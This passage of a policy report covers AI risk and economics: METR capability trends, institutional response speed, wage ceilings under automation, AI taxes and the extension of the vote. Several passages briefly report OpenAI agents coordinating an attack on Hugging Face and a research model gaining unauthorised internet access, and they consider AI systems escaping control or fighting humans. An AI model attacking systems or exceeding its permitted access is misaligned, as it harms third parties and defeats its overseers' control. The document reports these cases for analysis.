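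Trust would be harder still, because AI keeps improving. When power shifts slowly, the declining side can adjust the terms a little at a time, but a sudden jump in ability leaves no time for this. Some of the most obvious compromises would also shift power. Accepting an off switch would weaken the AI, and letting it improve itself would strengthen it. Each side might therefore refuse the concession the other needed to feel safe.

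Goldstein also thinks that a war with AI would be hard to limit. In the paper's example, each side gets a payoff of 0.4 if both hold back and 0.1 if both fight without limits. If only one side holds back, it gets nothing and the other gets 0.3. Holding back is therefore better only for a side that thinks the other is more than 50% likely to do the same. Human enemies have drawn this confidence from obvious boundaries, such as a coastline or the difference between soldiers and civilians. AI systems may have no civilians for humans to spare in return for the AIs sparing ours, and their data centres may stand inside human cities.

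The argument assumes that AI systems could act together against people. The agents that attacked Hugging Face coordinated, but they belonged to one company and shared a short-lived aim. AI systems that work for rival states and firms might have more in common with their owners than with one another. Goldstein would encourage this by giving AI systems political rights within existing countries. Goldstein also suggests giving them their own territory, such as Antarctica, so that both sides would have a border to respect. This might limit a war, but the territory would also give AI systems a base to fight from.

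### Steps to lower the risk

Some precautions address war between states. In November 2024 the American and Chinese presidents, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping, agreed that humans, not AI, should control nuclear weapons. The agreement does not cover AI systems that advise those humans or automated conventional forces that might start a crisis. Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, warns in the Perry World House collection that hotlines may be too slow for a war between automated forces unless governments prepare in advance. In 2025 he saw no public evidence of much preparation. Governments set up nuclear hotlines only after the Cuban Missile Crisis showed the need for them.

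Rivals could also share ways to keep AI under control. During the Cold War, the United States gave the Soviet Union information about locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues think that alignment research could spread in the same way, because no state gains if a rival loses control of a superintelligence. They are less hopeful about permanent limits on AI development, since better methods will probably eventually let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware.

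*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes discouraging attacks by making the American AI industry more resilient, much as the superpowers made their nuclear forces able to survive a first strike. MIRI wants a global "off switch" for AI development. Governments would track the chips needed for AI, confine advanced work to a limited number of monitored sites, and agree in advance who could order a shutdown.

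An industry that could keep working through a foreign attack would be harder to shut down if its own AI became dangerous. A government might solve this by making sure that only it could shut the industry down, but its rivals would then have to trust it to do so in time.

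## How fast change arrives compared with how fast institutions adapt

Governments can stop a dangerous AI project only if they act faster than the danger grows, and the forecasts described so far assume very different speeds. The relevant speeds are those of AI's *capability*, its *adoption*, its *economic effect* (on output and productivity), and the *institutional response* (the rules that governments and companies make and enforce). Capability rose very fast in 2026, but AI had little measurable effect on productivity, and several new laws had not yet taken effect.

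### How fast AI is improving

METR measures an AI model's capability by its *time horizon*, the length of task at which the model succeeds half the time. Length means how long the task takes skilled people, and most of the tasks are in software. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that time horizons double about every 3.6 months. The longest time horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks with checkable answers.

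A doubling every 3.6 months is a tenfold increase each year. In January, METR (2026) had estimated a doubling time of about 196 days for the trend as a whole. *METR Time Horizons*, a post published soon afterwards, calculated that recent growth was already about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024. The post predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once companies were spending a sizable fraction of their computing power on reinforcement learning, a training method that rewards a model for successful results. Growth had not slowed by November.

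Researchers can be more confident about this rate than about any model's exact horizon. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, while a systematic error in the estimates of how long people take could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. In March, METR (2026) had only about 230 tasks, none of which took people more than 30 hours.

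Such noisy data can mislead even specialists. In January, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, guessed that the longest horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. METR then estimated 12 hours for a new model, with a range of 5.3 to 66 hours. In response, Cotra (2026) called the January forecasts much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. November's estimate of 27 hours is close to her original guess, although METR measured it on harder tasks.

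Progress has also been fast outside software. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) tested AI agents on real freelance projects that clients had paid people to do, and counted how often the result was at least as good as the professional's. The best agent achieved this on 2.5% of projects in October 2025. In November 2026, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Fable 5.2 had reached 41.3%, a sixteenfold increase in thirteen months. Fable 5.2 still fell short of the professional's work on most projects, and two other leading models reached only about 21%.

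### Why longer tasks do not mean equal social change

METR's main measure counts a task as within reach if the model succeeds half the time, and few employers would accept that success rate from a worker. If nobody checks the results, an agent that succeeds at each task 50% of the time will complete a five-task project about 3% of the time. At 99% per task, the figure is about 95%. Reliability may therefore matter more to a firm than the length of the longest task an agent can sometimes finish.

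Agents also do worse on real work than on tests. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) measures how they perform on research inside the company. According to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026), without human help they completed 46% of tasks lasting two to four hours. They monitored training runs well but failed 75% of complex coding tasks in inference, the running of a trained model. An agent that completes almost half of such two-to-four-hour tasks has a time horizon of roughly that length, about a tenth of the 27 hours METR measured.

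The gap is larger at higher reliability. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) finds that, at an 80% success rate, horizons extrapolated from METR's data are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's, and that the gap is growing. One objection is that some of the real tasks may have been impossible. If 15% were, even a perfect agent would succeed only 85% of the time, and a few ordinary failures would push it below 80%. Another objection is that Anthropic, which has published much less, may be far ahead of both companies.

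Tests with automatic marking favour the work that AI developers can most easily train models to do. Epoch AI, a research group, found faster progress mainly in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. METR therefore added tasks that need judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when models designed AI evaluations, METR's staff found none of them useful. But the newest models were rated "borderline above the bar" on this work, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier, so models' judgment is improving too.

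Multiplying task length by a given factor does not raise difficulty by a constant amount. Fithian (2026) found in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that tasks lasting between 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier for models than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

The slow adoption that Narayanan and Kapoor expect would delay AI's benefits more reliably than its dangers, because criminals and AI agents that have escaped human control don't have to wait for anyone to change procedures.

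### Use and productivity

Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) reviewed American evidence up to about June 2026 in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*. They found that AI adoption was growing rapidly among consumers and firms, but that most firms used it lightly or not at all and its effects on productivity were small. Productivity growth had risen in recent years, but probably for reasons that predated generative AI. They still expect large and lasting gains and think that most of the transition lies ahead. Adoption is much further along inside AI companies, where some researchers use up to $23,000 worth of coding agents a day, according to Udinmwen.

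Data centre construction has had a clearer effect. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, Furman (2026) used the Federal Reserve's model of the economy to estimate that the construction boom had raised American output by about 0.3% by the third quarter of 2026, or about 0.6% including the accompanying rise in share prices. The effect is small because most of the equipment is imported. Spending above its earlier trend reached 1.3% of output, but about 1 percentage point of that went on imports.

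Furman's figures measure the boost from building data centres and from higher share prices, and leave out any gain from using AI. That boost would be much the same if the computers did no useful work. Furman thinks gains from using AI have begun, but calls the signs "debatable and not large".

Electricity took nearly forty years to show up in productivity statistics. If AI took as long, counting from the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, its gains would not be clear until the early 2060s. But investment is moving faster this time. *Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026) projects that AI investment will average about 3.6% of American output a year from 2025 to 2032, a larger share than in the electrification, railroad or telecommunications booms. Users also need less new equipment than factories adopting electricity did, because an office can run AI on the computers it already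 has. The office still has to reorganise, however, as those factories did, for instance by deciding who checks the work and who answers for it.

Small productivity effects after four years are consistent with either slow or abrupt change. Suppose AI has raised productivity by 0.1% so far and the gain doubles every year. In three years it would be 0.8%, which statisticians could easily mistake for an ordinary fluctuation. In seven years it would be almost 13%. If the gain instead grew by 0.1 percentage points a year, it would be only 0.8% after seven years.

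### A century of progress in a decade

MacAskill and Moorhouse give the fullest argument for abrupt change in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*. They start with the supply of research. Each year, efficiency gains let the same chips run about ten times as many AI systems of a given ability, and companies have about 2.5 times as much computing power to run them on. The number of AI researchers could therefore grow about 25-fold a year, while human research effort grows by about 4%. This growth makes little difference until AI can do almost all the intellectual work of research, but total effort would then rise enormously. They think AI will probably reach that point within two decades, and possibly well within one.

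Doubling research effort less than doubles progress, because researchers make the easier discoveries first and people working in parallel duplicate one another's work. Allowing for both effects, MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that achieving a century of progress in a decade would require research effort to grow at least 600-fold over that decade. In their conservative scenario, it grows fivefold a year, or about 10 million-fold in ten years. That is still about a thousand times the requirement after they raise it to 10,000-fold to allow for slow experiments and scarce equipment.

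The allowance for experiments is the weakest part of this calculation. Fitting a century of progress into a decade requires a tenfold speed-up, which is impossible if even a tenth of the work cannot be sped up, as with MIRI's imagined nation of scientists. MacAskill and Moorhouse answer that progress is an average across many fields, so very fast advances in mathematics or computer science could make up for slow ones in medicine. But the political effects also depend on which fields advance. A few years' progress in biological weapons could overwhelm a parliament, while a century of pure mathematics in ten years might have little effect on it.

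Institutions would not speed up along with technology. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the events of the past century happening ten times as fast, as if technology advanced at its usual pace but everyone was awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. The Cuban Missile Crisis would last 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that a decision made within twenty-four hours would probably have been quite different and much riskier.

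Some political schedules cannot easily change. If technology advanced at ten times the usual pace, a government elected for four years would deal with forty years' worth of new technology before the next election. AI advisers could help ministers understand their choices, but the ministers would still think at human speed. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore want governments to adopt AI tools for decision-making, and remove the bureaucratic obstacles to using them, before progress accelerates.

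### State laws and company pauses

American state laws on AI are one test of how quickly institutions respond. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers of the most advanced AI to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) says that developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue will have 72 hours to report such incidents. A similar Illinois law, signed in July 2026, also takes effect at the start of 2027. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), it is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, but the audits do not begin until 2028.

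The audits start about 18 months after the signature. At METR's rate, time horizons double five times in that period, growing by a factor of 32. At the older rate of one doubling every 196 days, they would grow by a factor of about 7. At METR's rate, each audit would cover systems with horizons about ten times as long as those at the previous audit. If a parliament needed three years to write a law, as in the earlier example about Altman's exponential curve, horizons would grow about a thousandfold in the meantime.

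A factor of 32 on METR's tests does not mean that AI will be 32 times as disruptive or the law 32 times as outdated. How quickly a law becomes outdated also depends on what it requires. A rule that lists particular dangerous abilities can become obsolete within months, while a duty to audit a developer every year can cover systems that did not exist when the legislature voted, provided the auditors know how to examine them.

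Companies can act much faster than legislatures. In *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules* (2026), Axios reported that OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning on 18 August, about a month after its agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a second pause, from 20 September to 1 October, in the training and evaluation of its most capable models after a research model gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI now trains its most advanced models without live internet access, and a central system can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

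An eleven-day pause is only about a tenth of METR's doubling time. Engineers can repair a fault in that time, but a legislature could do very little. OpenAI also chose for itself when to stop and when to start again. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called in September for AI companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules. Mandatory rules could make pauses easier, because a company that stops alone may lose ground to its competitors.

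### The forecasting dispute

Forecasters who follow the same evidence still disagree widely. Earlier in 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel thought superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, published in November, he predicted that AI would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. AI's rapid progress in mathematics was a major reason for the change.

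Two weeks later Patel published a debate, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, in which the researcher Ege Erdil was more cautious. Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, and his median estimate for full automation was 2040. These forecasts may differ less than their dates do, because full automation would presumably include physical work as well as expertise. Even a 20% chance gives governments little time to delay, since the Illinois audits begin only a year before 2029.

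The best evidence for Patel's side is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), capabilities have advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half, with a range from 1.3 to 3 times, and AI's own research work probably accounts for most of the acceleration. METR saw no bottleneck that would stop this acceleration from continuing, and Mowshowitz writes that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away.

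Outsiders cannot check much of this. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and METR notes that much of it had several plausible interpretations. OpenAI gives a more cautious account of its own research in *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026). The company says it has reached its goal of building an automated "research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, and it aims to have an automated researcher by March 2028. But it expects overall progress to be slower than its measures of coding and experiments suggest, and people still choose which ideas to pursue.

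If research speed doubled once, a discovery due in ten years would arrive in five. An intelligence explosion requires research to keep speeding up. MacAskill and Moorhouse explain that for this to happen, each doubling of research effort must continue to at least double the performance of AI software. If one generation of AI researchers doubled the performance of the next, but that next generation achieved only a 1.5-fold improvement, the acceleration would soon fade. Based on past gains in software efficiency, they put the chance of accelerating progress at roughly even.

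Mathematics is an imperfect guide to this question because a computer can check a proof, while it may take months of expensive experiments to find out whether a new direction in AI research is any good. Patel's inference therefore depends on whether the skills that models gained from checkable problems carry over to choosing good research questions. METR's evaluation-design tasks test something close to this, and models have so far improved on them from a low level.

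### Evidence that could decide between the views

Some observations would count much more strongly for one view than for the other.

| What to observe | Would favour slow adoption | Would favour abrupt change |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of AI research | AI keeps it at about twice the old pace | The speed-up grows with each generation of models |
| Agents on real work in AI companies | Their horizons stay far below those in tests | The gap closes, even at an 80% success rate |
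| Research judgment | Models remain borderline at designing useful evaluations | Researchers prefer the models' designs to their own |
| Ordinary firms | Most keep their old organisation and use AI lightly | Firms that hand whole processes to AI quickly outgrow their rivals |
| Productivity | Gains build up over decades as firms reorganise | Many industries see gains far above past rates within a year or two |

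Spending on data centres would be weak evidence of how fast change is arriving, because it reflects what investors expect AI to do. A crash would also be weak evidence, because investors could have overpaid even if AI kept improving. Furman's model suggests that if the construction boom ended and the gains in AI shares disappeared, American growth would be about half a percentage point lower the following year and a quarter of a point lower the year after.

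If AI is adopted slowly, evidence can safely build up over many years, but if change is abrupt, the evidence may become conclusive only when little time is left to act. The earliest signs of abrupt change would probably appear inside AI companies, long before they showed up in national statistics. Naam, who expects slower progress than Mowshowitz does, criticises Anthropic for redacting METR's evidence and wants AI companies to compete to publish detailed data on how their systems perform at real work. A legislature that received such data every month could start writing rules years before one that waited for productivity figures.

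## What happens to wages, taxes and markets when AI can do the work

Productivity figures would also be a poor guide to how workers were doing, because output can grow quickly while wages fall. An economy like that would count as stable by the usual standard, since there would be no slump, but many people might no longer be able to earn a living.

In July 2026 a group of economists and AI researchers warned that AI may become radically more powerful within ten years and could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, in far less time. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026) names Erik Brynjolfsson, Ajay Agrawal, Anton Korinek and Tom Cunningham as the organisers and reports more than 200 signatories, including 16 Nobel laureates. Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* (2026) reported nearly 2,000 signatures within days, including those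 of Paul Krugman on the left and Tyler Cowen on the right. The signatories do not claim to have answers, as Fortune (2026) points out. The statement mentions both large-scale job losses and major gains in living standards, so people who expect opposite outcomes could sign it, and their signatures show only that they take the possibility of such a transformation seriously.

### An economy that runs on computing power

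In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) models an economy in which computers can do all valuable work, given enough computing power. Computing power is scarce at first but keeps growing. The model divides work into *bottleneck* and *supplementary* work. Bottleneck work is work the economy must have more of to keep growing, such as producing energy, delivering goods and advancing science. Supplementary work is useful, but growth can continue without more of it. Hospitality, crafts and academic economics may be examples.

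Machines eventually do every kind of bottleneck work. Suppose only people repaired power lines while machines did more and more of everything else. A shortage of repairs would hold back the whole economy, and the price of repairs would rise until it was worth using computing power for them too. Comparative advantage does not prevent this, because a trading partner with enough resources has no reason to specialise completely. People may still repair lines alongside the machines.

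If all work is bottleneck work, output then becomes

*Y* = *A*(*Q* + *H*),

where *Q* is the economy's computing power, *H* is the computing power it would take to replace all human workers, and *A* is what one unit of computing power produces. Once *Q* is much larger than *H*, doubling computing power almost doubles output, however many people work. If AI also does scientific research, output grows faster than computing power, at a rate of *g*(1 + 1/*β*), where *g* is the growth rate of computing power and *β* measures how quickly discoveries get harder to make. With *g* at 20% a year and *β* at 2, output would grow by 30% a year. That is extremely fast, but it is not an explosion unless the growth of computing power itself explodes.

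Workers' share of income is *H*/(*Q* + *H*), which falls towards zero as *Q* grows. Restrepo cites estimates of 10<sup>16</sup> to 10<sup>18</sup> operations a second for a human brain and 10<sup>21</sup> for all the world's computers combined, so those computers match 1,000 to 100,000 brains. If replacing a person took as much computing power as a brain, and all eight billion people worked, computing power would have to grow at least 8 million-fold before the labour share fell to 1%. That would take 17 to 22 years at the 2.5-fold yearly growth that MacAskill and Moorhouse assume for AI companies. It would take less time if AI could do people's work with less computing power than a brain.

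### The ceiling on wages

No employer will pay a person more than it costs to have a machine do the same work. Suppose it takes 10 units of computing power to replace an hour of a bookkeeper's work and 40 units, including the energy for a robot, to replace an hour of a plumber's. The most an employer will pay for an hour of work is then the price of 10 units for the bookkeeper and 40 for the plumber.

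| Price of a unit of computing power | Most a bookkeeper can earn in an hour | Most a plumber can earn in an hour |
|---|---|---|
| $20 | $200 | $800 |
| $5 | $50 | $200 |
| $2 | $20 | $80 |

If the bookkeeper and the plumber both earned $30 an hour before AI, the ceiling affects neither wage while computing power is expensive. Once computing power falls to $2 a unit, the bookkeeper must accept $20 an hour. In Restrepo's model, people who do the same work as machines end up earning exactly the ceiling, so the plumber's wage rises to $80. People in supplementary work that firms don't automate earn less than their ceiling, since otherwise firms would automate that work too.

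The price of computing power stops falling before it reaches zero, because an extra unit can always produce a little more of everything. Better software may not lower the ceiling on wages. If every task needed only a tenth as much computing power, each unit would produce ten times as much and cost ten times as much, so wages would stay the same. Workers lose when machines' efficiency improves more at their jobs than at other people's.

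Restrepo proves that total wages cannot fall below their level before computers did any work. If 1% of workers moved to a zone without AI, they would produce what they used to. Competitive markets already arrange work efficiently, so the move could not raise total output. These workers must therefore contribute at least as much in the AI economy as they would produce in the zone. The proof fails if production also needs scarce land or energy, because workers in the zone would have to compete with machines for these resources.

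How abruptly wages change depends on what limits automation. If the limit is computing power, machines take over tasks gradually and workers have time to move to others. If the limit is knowing how to automate a task, wages can drop suddenly. For example, plumbers might earn $150 an hour while nobody can build a robot plumber, because the growing economy badly needs them, but they would earn $80 as soon as somebody built one. Restrepo expects inequality to rise sharply in this second case and considers how workers could share the risk to be a central policy question.

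### How much work stays beyond machines

Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, rank tasks by how much computing power they require and assume that machines become able to do increasingly complex ones. In their model, the tasks complement one another, so an economy cannot make up for too little of one by doing more of another. Machines and workers are equally productive at any task both can do.

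Suppose there are *K* machines per worker and machines can do a share *m* of all tasks. With a moderate degree of complementarity (an elasticity of substitution of 0.5), output per worker is *Y* = 1/(*m*²/*K* + (1 − *m*)²) and the wage is (1 − *m*)²*Y*². These formulas hold until *m* reaches *K*/(*K* + 1), after which both stay constant. With four machines per worker, the results are:

| Share of tasks machines can do | Output per worker | Wage | Labour share |
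|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 1.0 | 100% |
| 50% | 3.2 | 2.6 | 80% |
| 70% | 4.7 | 2.0 | 42% |
| 80% or more | 5.0 | 1.0 | 20% |

At first, automation lets people concentrate on tasks machines cannot do, and their work becomes more valuable. Later, there is too little of that work for everyone. Some people must then compete directly with machines, and everyone's wage falls to the price of a machine's work. In this example, wages fall to that level when people are still essential to a fifth of all tasks.

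More machines can raise wages again. With 36 machines per worker, the wage would be about 9.5 even if machines could do 90% of tasks. Korinek and Suh therefore describe a race between automation and the accumulation of capital. If machines can do a share *m* of tasks, labour stays scarce only if there are more than *m*/(1 − *m*) machines per worker. That threshold is 9 when machines can do 90% of tasks and 99 when they can do 99%, and no number of machines is enough when they can do everything.

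Korinek and Suh simulate four scenarios:

- If human tasks have no upper limit of complexity and machines master a constant fraction of the remaining ones each period, wages rise forever, at about the pace of the past century.
- If machines master everything within 20 years, output grows far faster but wages collapse.
- If this takes only five years, growth is faster still, and wages collapse sooner.
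- If AI quickly automates many tasks but a long tail of harder ones remains, wages collapse and then recover once enough capital has accumulated.

The two models are compatible, though Restrepo's conclusion sounds more hopeful. In the table, the wage falls from 2.6 to 1.0, which is what people earned without any machines. Restrepo's proof guarantees only that total wages won't fall below that level. Machines already raise today's wages, so wages could fall a long way without contradicting the proof.

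Society could also reserve some jobs for people. Korinek and Suh call these "nostalgic jobs" and give priests and judges as examples. Enough of them would keep labour scarce and let wages grow even after machines could do everything. Slowing automation would also raise wages, but the economy would forgo a growing share of its potential output.

### New tasks for people

Automation has also created work. In earlier research, Restrepo and Daron Acemoglu argued that technology displaces people from some tasks but also creates new ones in which people have the advantage. Wossnig (2026) reports in *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* that they found the two effects roughly balanced in the United States until 1987, and that the creation of new tasks has been weaker since. In Wossnig's simulation of an automating economy, the labour share settles at about 40% if no new tasks appear and about 60%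 if new tasks keep pace with the ones that machines take.

Korinek and Suh object that new jobs only recombine old abilities. Writing instructions for AI models is a new job, but people were deciding what they wanted, writing requests, reading answers and judging whether to try again long before AI. A machine that could do all of these things could do the new job as soon as somebody invented it. New tasks can therefore protect workers only while machines lack some human ability, and superhuman AI would lack very few. The July statement asks for institutions that will make AI complement people, but this would become harder as machines gained more human abilities.

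In August 2026 the Stanford Digital Economy Lab reported no widespread job displacement, but found that an employment gap it links to AI had widened to 19% for young workers. This is consistent with AI replacing beginners first, but it does not show whether new tasks will eventually provide work for them.

### Smaller shares and lower living standards

A collapse in the labour share does not by itself make anyone poorer. Suppose workers earn 60 out of a total output of 100. If output rises a hundredfold while wages only double, workers earn 120 out of 10,000. Their share has fallen from 60% to 1.2%, but they can buy twice as much of anything whose price has not changed.

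The prices of scarce things would change, however. Consider a family that earns 100 and spends 30 of it on rent for its land. If its income doubles to 200 but rich owners of computing power bid up rents tenfold, the same plot costs 300, more than the family earns. Restrepo replies that AI would help to expand the supply of land and energy, and that the total of wages and income from land would still rise, though people who own no land would receive none of the land income. Korinek and Suh find that if the supply of some essential material cannot grow at all, economic growth eventually stops and wages collapse.

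Living standards can also suffer for a long time when wages stay flat rather than fall. In Britain between about 1790 and 1830, real wages stagnated while output per worker rose rapidly. Economic historians call this period Engels' Pause. *Position* describes how children went to work in factories to support their parents and how diseases such as cholera spread. New jobs eventually came, but the pause lasted as long as a working life.

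### Taxes that depend on wages

Most governments would lose revenue just as more people needed help. Wossnig notes that tax makes up about a third of the cost of employing someone in rich countries. If a firm replaces a worker who costs $90,000 a year, the state loses about $30,000 in tax. If the AI costs $20,000, the firm's profit rises by $70,000, and a 25% profit tax recovers only $17,500 of the loss. The $20,000 may go to an AI company in another country.

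*Position* uses a formula from the economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood for the most that a government could ever raise by taxing work, as a share of national output:

(1 − *α*) / (1 + *ε*(1 − *α*)).

Here *α* is capital's share of income, and *ε* measures how strongly the taxable labour base responds to taxation. With *ε* at 0.5, the maximum is 46% of output when capital gets 40% of income, but only 9.5% when capital gets 90%. Korinek and Lockwood would therefore rely on consumption taxes as long as people do most of the consuming. If AI systems also came to use resources for their own ends, governments would have to tax AI capital directly.

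*Position* recommends a "token tax", a percentage surcharge on the price of using an AI model. A *token* is the unit of text that models process and companies bill for. Cloud providers would check the token counts, and the customer's country would receive the tax, even if the model ran elsewhere. One critic, Dave Friedman, objects that AI companies decide how to count tokens. He also argues that the price per token has fallen roughly two-hundredfold a year, so any fixed charge per token would soon be either far too high or too low to matter. A percentage avoids part of that problem, though revenue would still shrink if prices fell faster than use grew.

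A more serious weakness is that *Position* would exempt AI services that one business sells to another, to avoid discouraging investment. In an automated economy, firms would do most of the computing and people would buy the finished goods. The tax would therefore miss most AI use, while an ordinary sales tax on those goods would cover the value of the AI used to make them.

### Testing the remedies in a simulation

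Wossnig's simulation follows 2,000 households, their employers, a government and foreign investors over 600 periods of automation. It assumes that the owner of a leading AI model can charge well above cost. In a simulated country that imports its AI, licence fees come to about 13% of national output. Local firms deduct these fees from their taxable profits, so corporation tax raises almost nothing. The foreign owner uses the fee income to buy local companies.

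| Policy in a country that imports its AI | Revenue as a share of output | Capital that foreigners end up owning |
|---|---|---|
| No new tax | 0% | 69% |
| 15% tax on income from robots | 1.5% | 64% |
| 10% levy on AI revenue | 3.7% | 51% |
| 30% tax on licence fees leaving the country, paid out to residents | 4.0% | 40% |
| Robot tax and AI levy, with the computers at home | 5.2% | 48% |

A robot tax is easy to collect because a robot has to be physically present where it works. But it raises little, because competition keeps the profits from robots low and most of the surplus goes to whoever owns the AI model, possibly in another country. In a country that is home to the AI companies, the AI profits stay in the country but go to people who already own shares. The government can tax those shareholders' wealth.

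In a simpler version of the simulation, a 2% wealth tax cut the *Gini coefficient* of wealth, which is 0 if everyone owns the same amount and 1 if one person owns everything, from 0.63 to 0.15. A 30% income tax that funded a universal basic income, an equal payment to everyone, left the coefficient at 0.58. When a 15% income tax funded the basic income, public debt grew explosively because taxes were too low to cover what the government had promised. A citizens' fund that owned shares and paid everyone a dividend failed for the same reason.

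The figure of 0.15 is too optimistic. The simulated state takes part of the wealth tax directly in shares, at their value in the accounts, without any fall in their price. It ends up owning most of the country's companies, so households are more equal partly because the government holds the wealth that once made them unequal. Wossnig accepts that the size of the effect is an upper bound. A government with that much capital would also need its citizens' taxes less.

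Several other results depend on assumptions that nobody can check yet. Leading AI companies were still making losses when Wossnig wrote, so the 13% is a guess about a mature market. If the foreign owner took its profits home as goods instead of buying companies, it would end up with none of the country's capital, though output would be about a quarter lower. If AI companies responded to the taxes by offering less, output could fall to 78% of its untaxed level. Unemployment settles at 10–20% in one case and approaches half the workforce in another, largely because of an assumption about how often displaced workers lose their jobs instead of accepting lower pay. The ranking of the taxes is more reliable, because it stayed the same when Wossnig varied the size of the licence fees.

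The simulation also leaves out international politics. The United States has threatened tariffs against countries that tax its technology companies, and Canada has repealed its digital tax. A country could instead encourage freely available AI models, which would make AI cheap and keep profits from flowing abroad. But then there would be no large profits to tax, and displaced workers would still need an income.

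Whether a basic income was enough to live on would depend more on economic growth than on the choice of tax. In a country that produces $80,000 per person, a levy that raised 3.7% of output would pay everyone $2,960 a year. If output rose tenfold, the same levy would pay $29,600. Wage taxes could therefore collapse some years before AI taxes could replace people's earnings. Restrepo suggests treating computing power as a public resource, like land, and sharing the income from it. That would give people a claim on whatever grew fastest, but they would have to acquire the claim before computing power became very valuable. Otherwise, they would have to pay its owners or tax them.

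### The fall in AI shares

Financial markets can become unstable long before machines can do everyone's work. The value of an AI company depends mostly on profits it has yet to make. In June 2026, Wossnig wrote that the leading developers did not expect consistent profits until about 2029 or 2030, so anyone who invested in them was betting on a market that did not exist yet.

AI shares fell in the autumn of 2026, when investors began to worry about how companies would finance their AI spending and whether it would pay off. These are risks of an investment boom and would exist even if AI never replaced another worker, so the fall is almost no evidence of what superhuman AI would do to the economy.

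Small changes in expectations can cause such a fall. If a company will earn a profit *π* next year, its profits will grow at a rate *g* forever, and investors want a return of *r*, its shares are worth *π*/(*r* − *g*). With *r* at 10% and *g* at 7%, they are worth about 33 times next year's profit. If investors lower their growth forecast to 6%, even with no change in the technology, the shares are worth 25 times the profit, a drop of a quarter.

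The damage from a crash depends largely on how the boom was financed. Shareholders can absorb losses, though they end up poorer. If companies borrowed heavily to build data centres and could not repay, the losses would spread to lenders and perhaps to firms that had nothing to do with AI. Governments know how to respond to this kind of crisis. Central banks can lend to sound banks, and legislatures can support spending until investment recovers, but neither measure would restore wages that had fallen because machines did the work more cheaply.

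If competition made very capable AI almost free, the companies that developed it might lose most of their value while other firms used it to replace their staff. People who had bought AI shares as insurance against losing their jobs could lose their savings and their wages. A public fund that held land, energy and ordinary companies as well as AI shares would offer better protection.

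## Whether governments heed people they no longer need

The value of a public fund would depend on whether the government kept paying people from it. "The Intelligence Curse" and Ball's essay both assume that governments serve their citizens largely because they need the citizens' work, taxes or military service. If so, people whose work nobody needs might lose the vote, or keep it but find that it changes little.

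Being useful does not guarantee people a political voice. Enslaved people were essential to the economy of the American South but could not vote. Foreigners do most of the work in Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, yet they cannot vote there and the government can deport them. Workers have leverage only if they can collectively refuse to work or make their rulers afraid.

### Why elites shared the vote

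Acemoglu and Robinson (2000), in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?*, argue that nineteenth-century elites extended the vote because they feared revolution and the poor would not have believed a mere promise of money. The elites did so even though the new voters would use the vote to tax them. Britain extended the vote in 1832, 1867 and 1884. Taxes rose from about 8% of national product in 1867 to 19% in 1927, and the Gini coefficient of income in England and Wales fell from 0.63 in 1871 to 0.44 in 1901.

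In one model, the poor can threaten a revolution only in some years. The elite can calm them by sharing its income, but it will stop sharing once the danger has passed. Giving the poor the vote lets them set taxes even in years when they can't threaten a revolution.

For example, suppose a poor family has 50 a year without redistribution, 65 with the highest workable tax, and 62.5 after a revolution that destroys part of the economy. Each future year counts for 90% as much as the one before. If a revolution is possible in only one year in ten, a promise to redistribute only in those years is worth about 53 a year to the family. The poor would rather revolt, so the elite gives them the vote. If a revolution is possible in nine years out of ten, the same promise is worth about 64, and the elite can prevent a revolt by redistributing, without giving up power. Acemoglu and Robinson think this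 may explain why Germany, which had the most developed socialist party of the time, created a welfare state.

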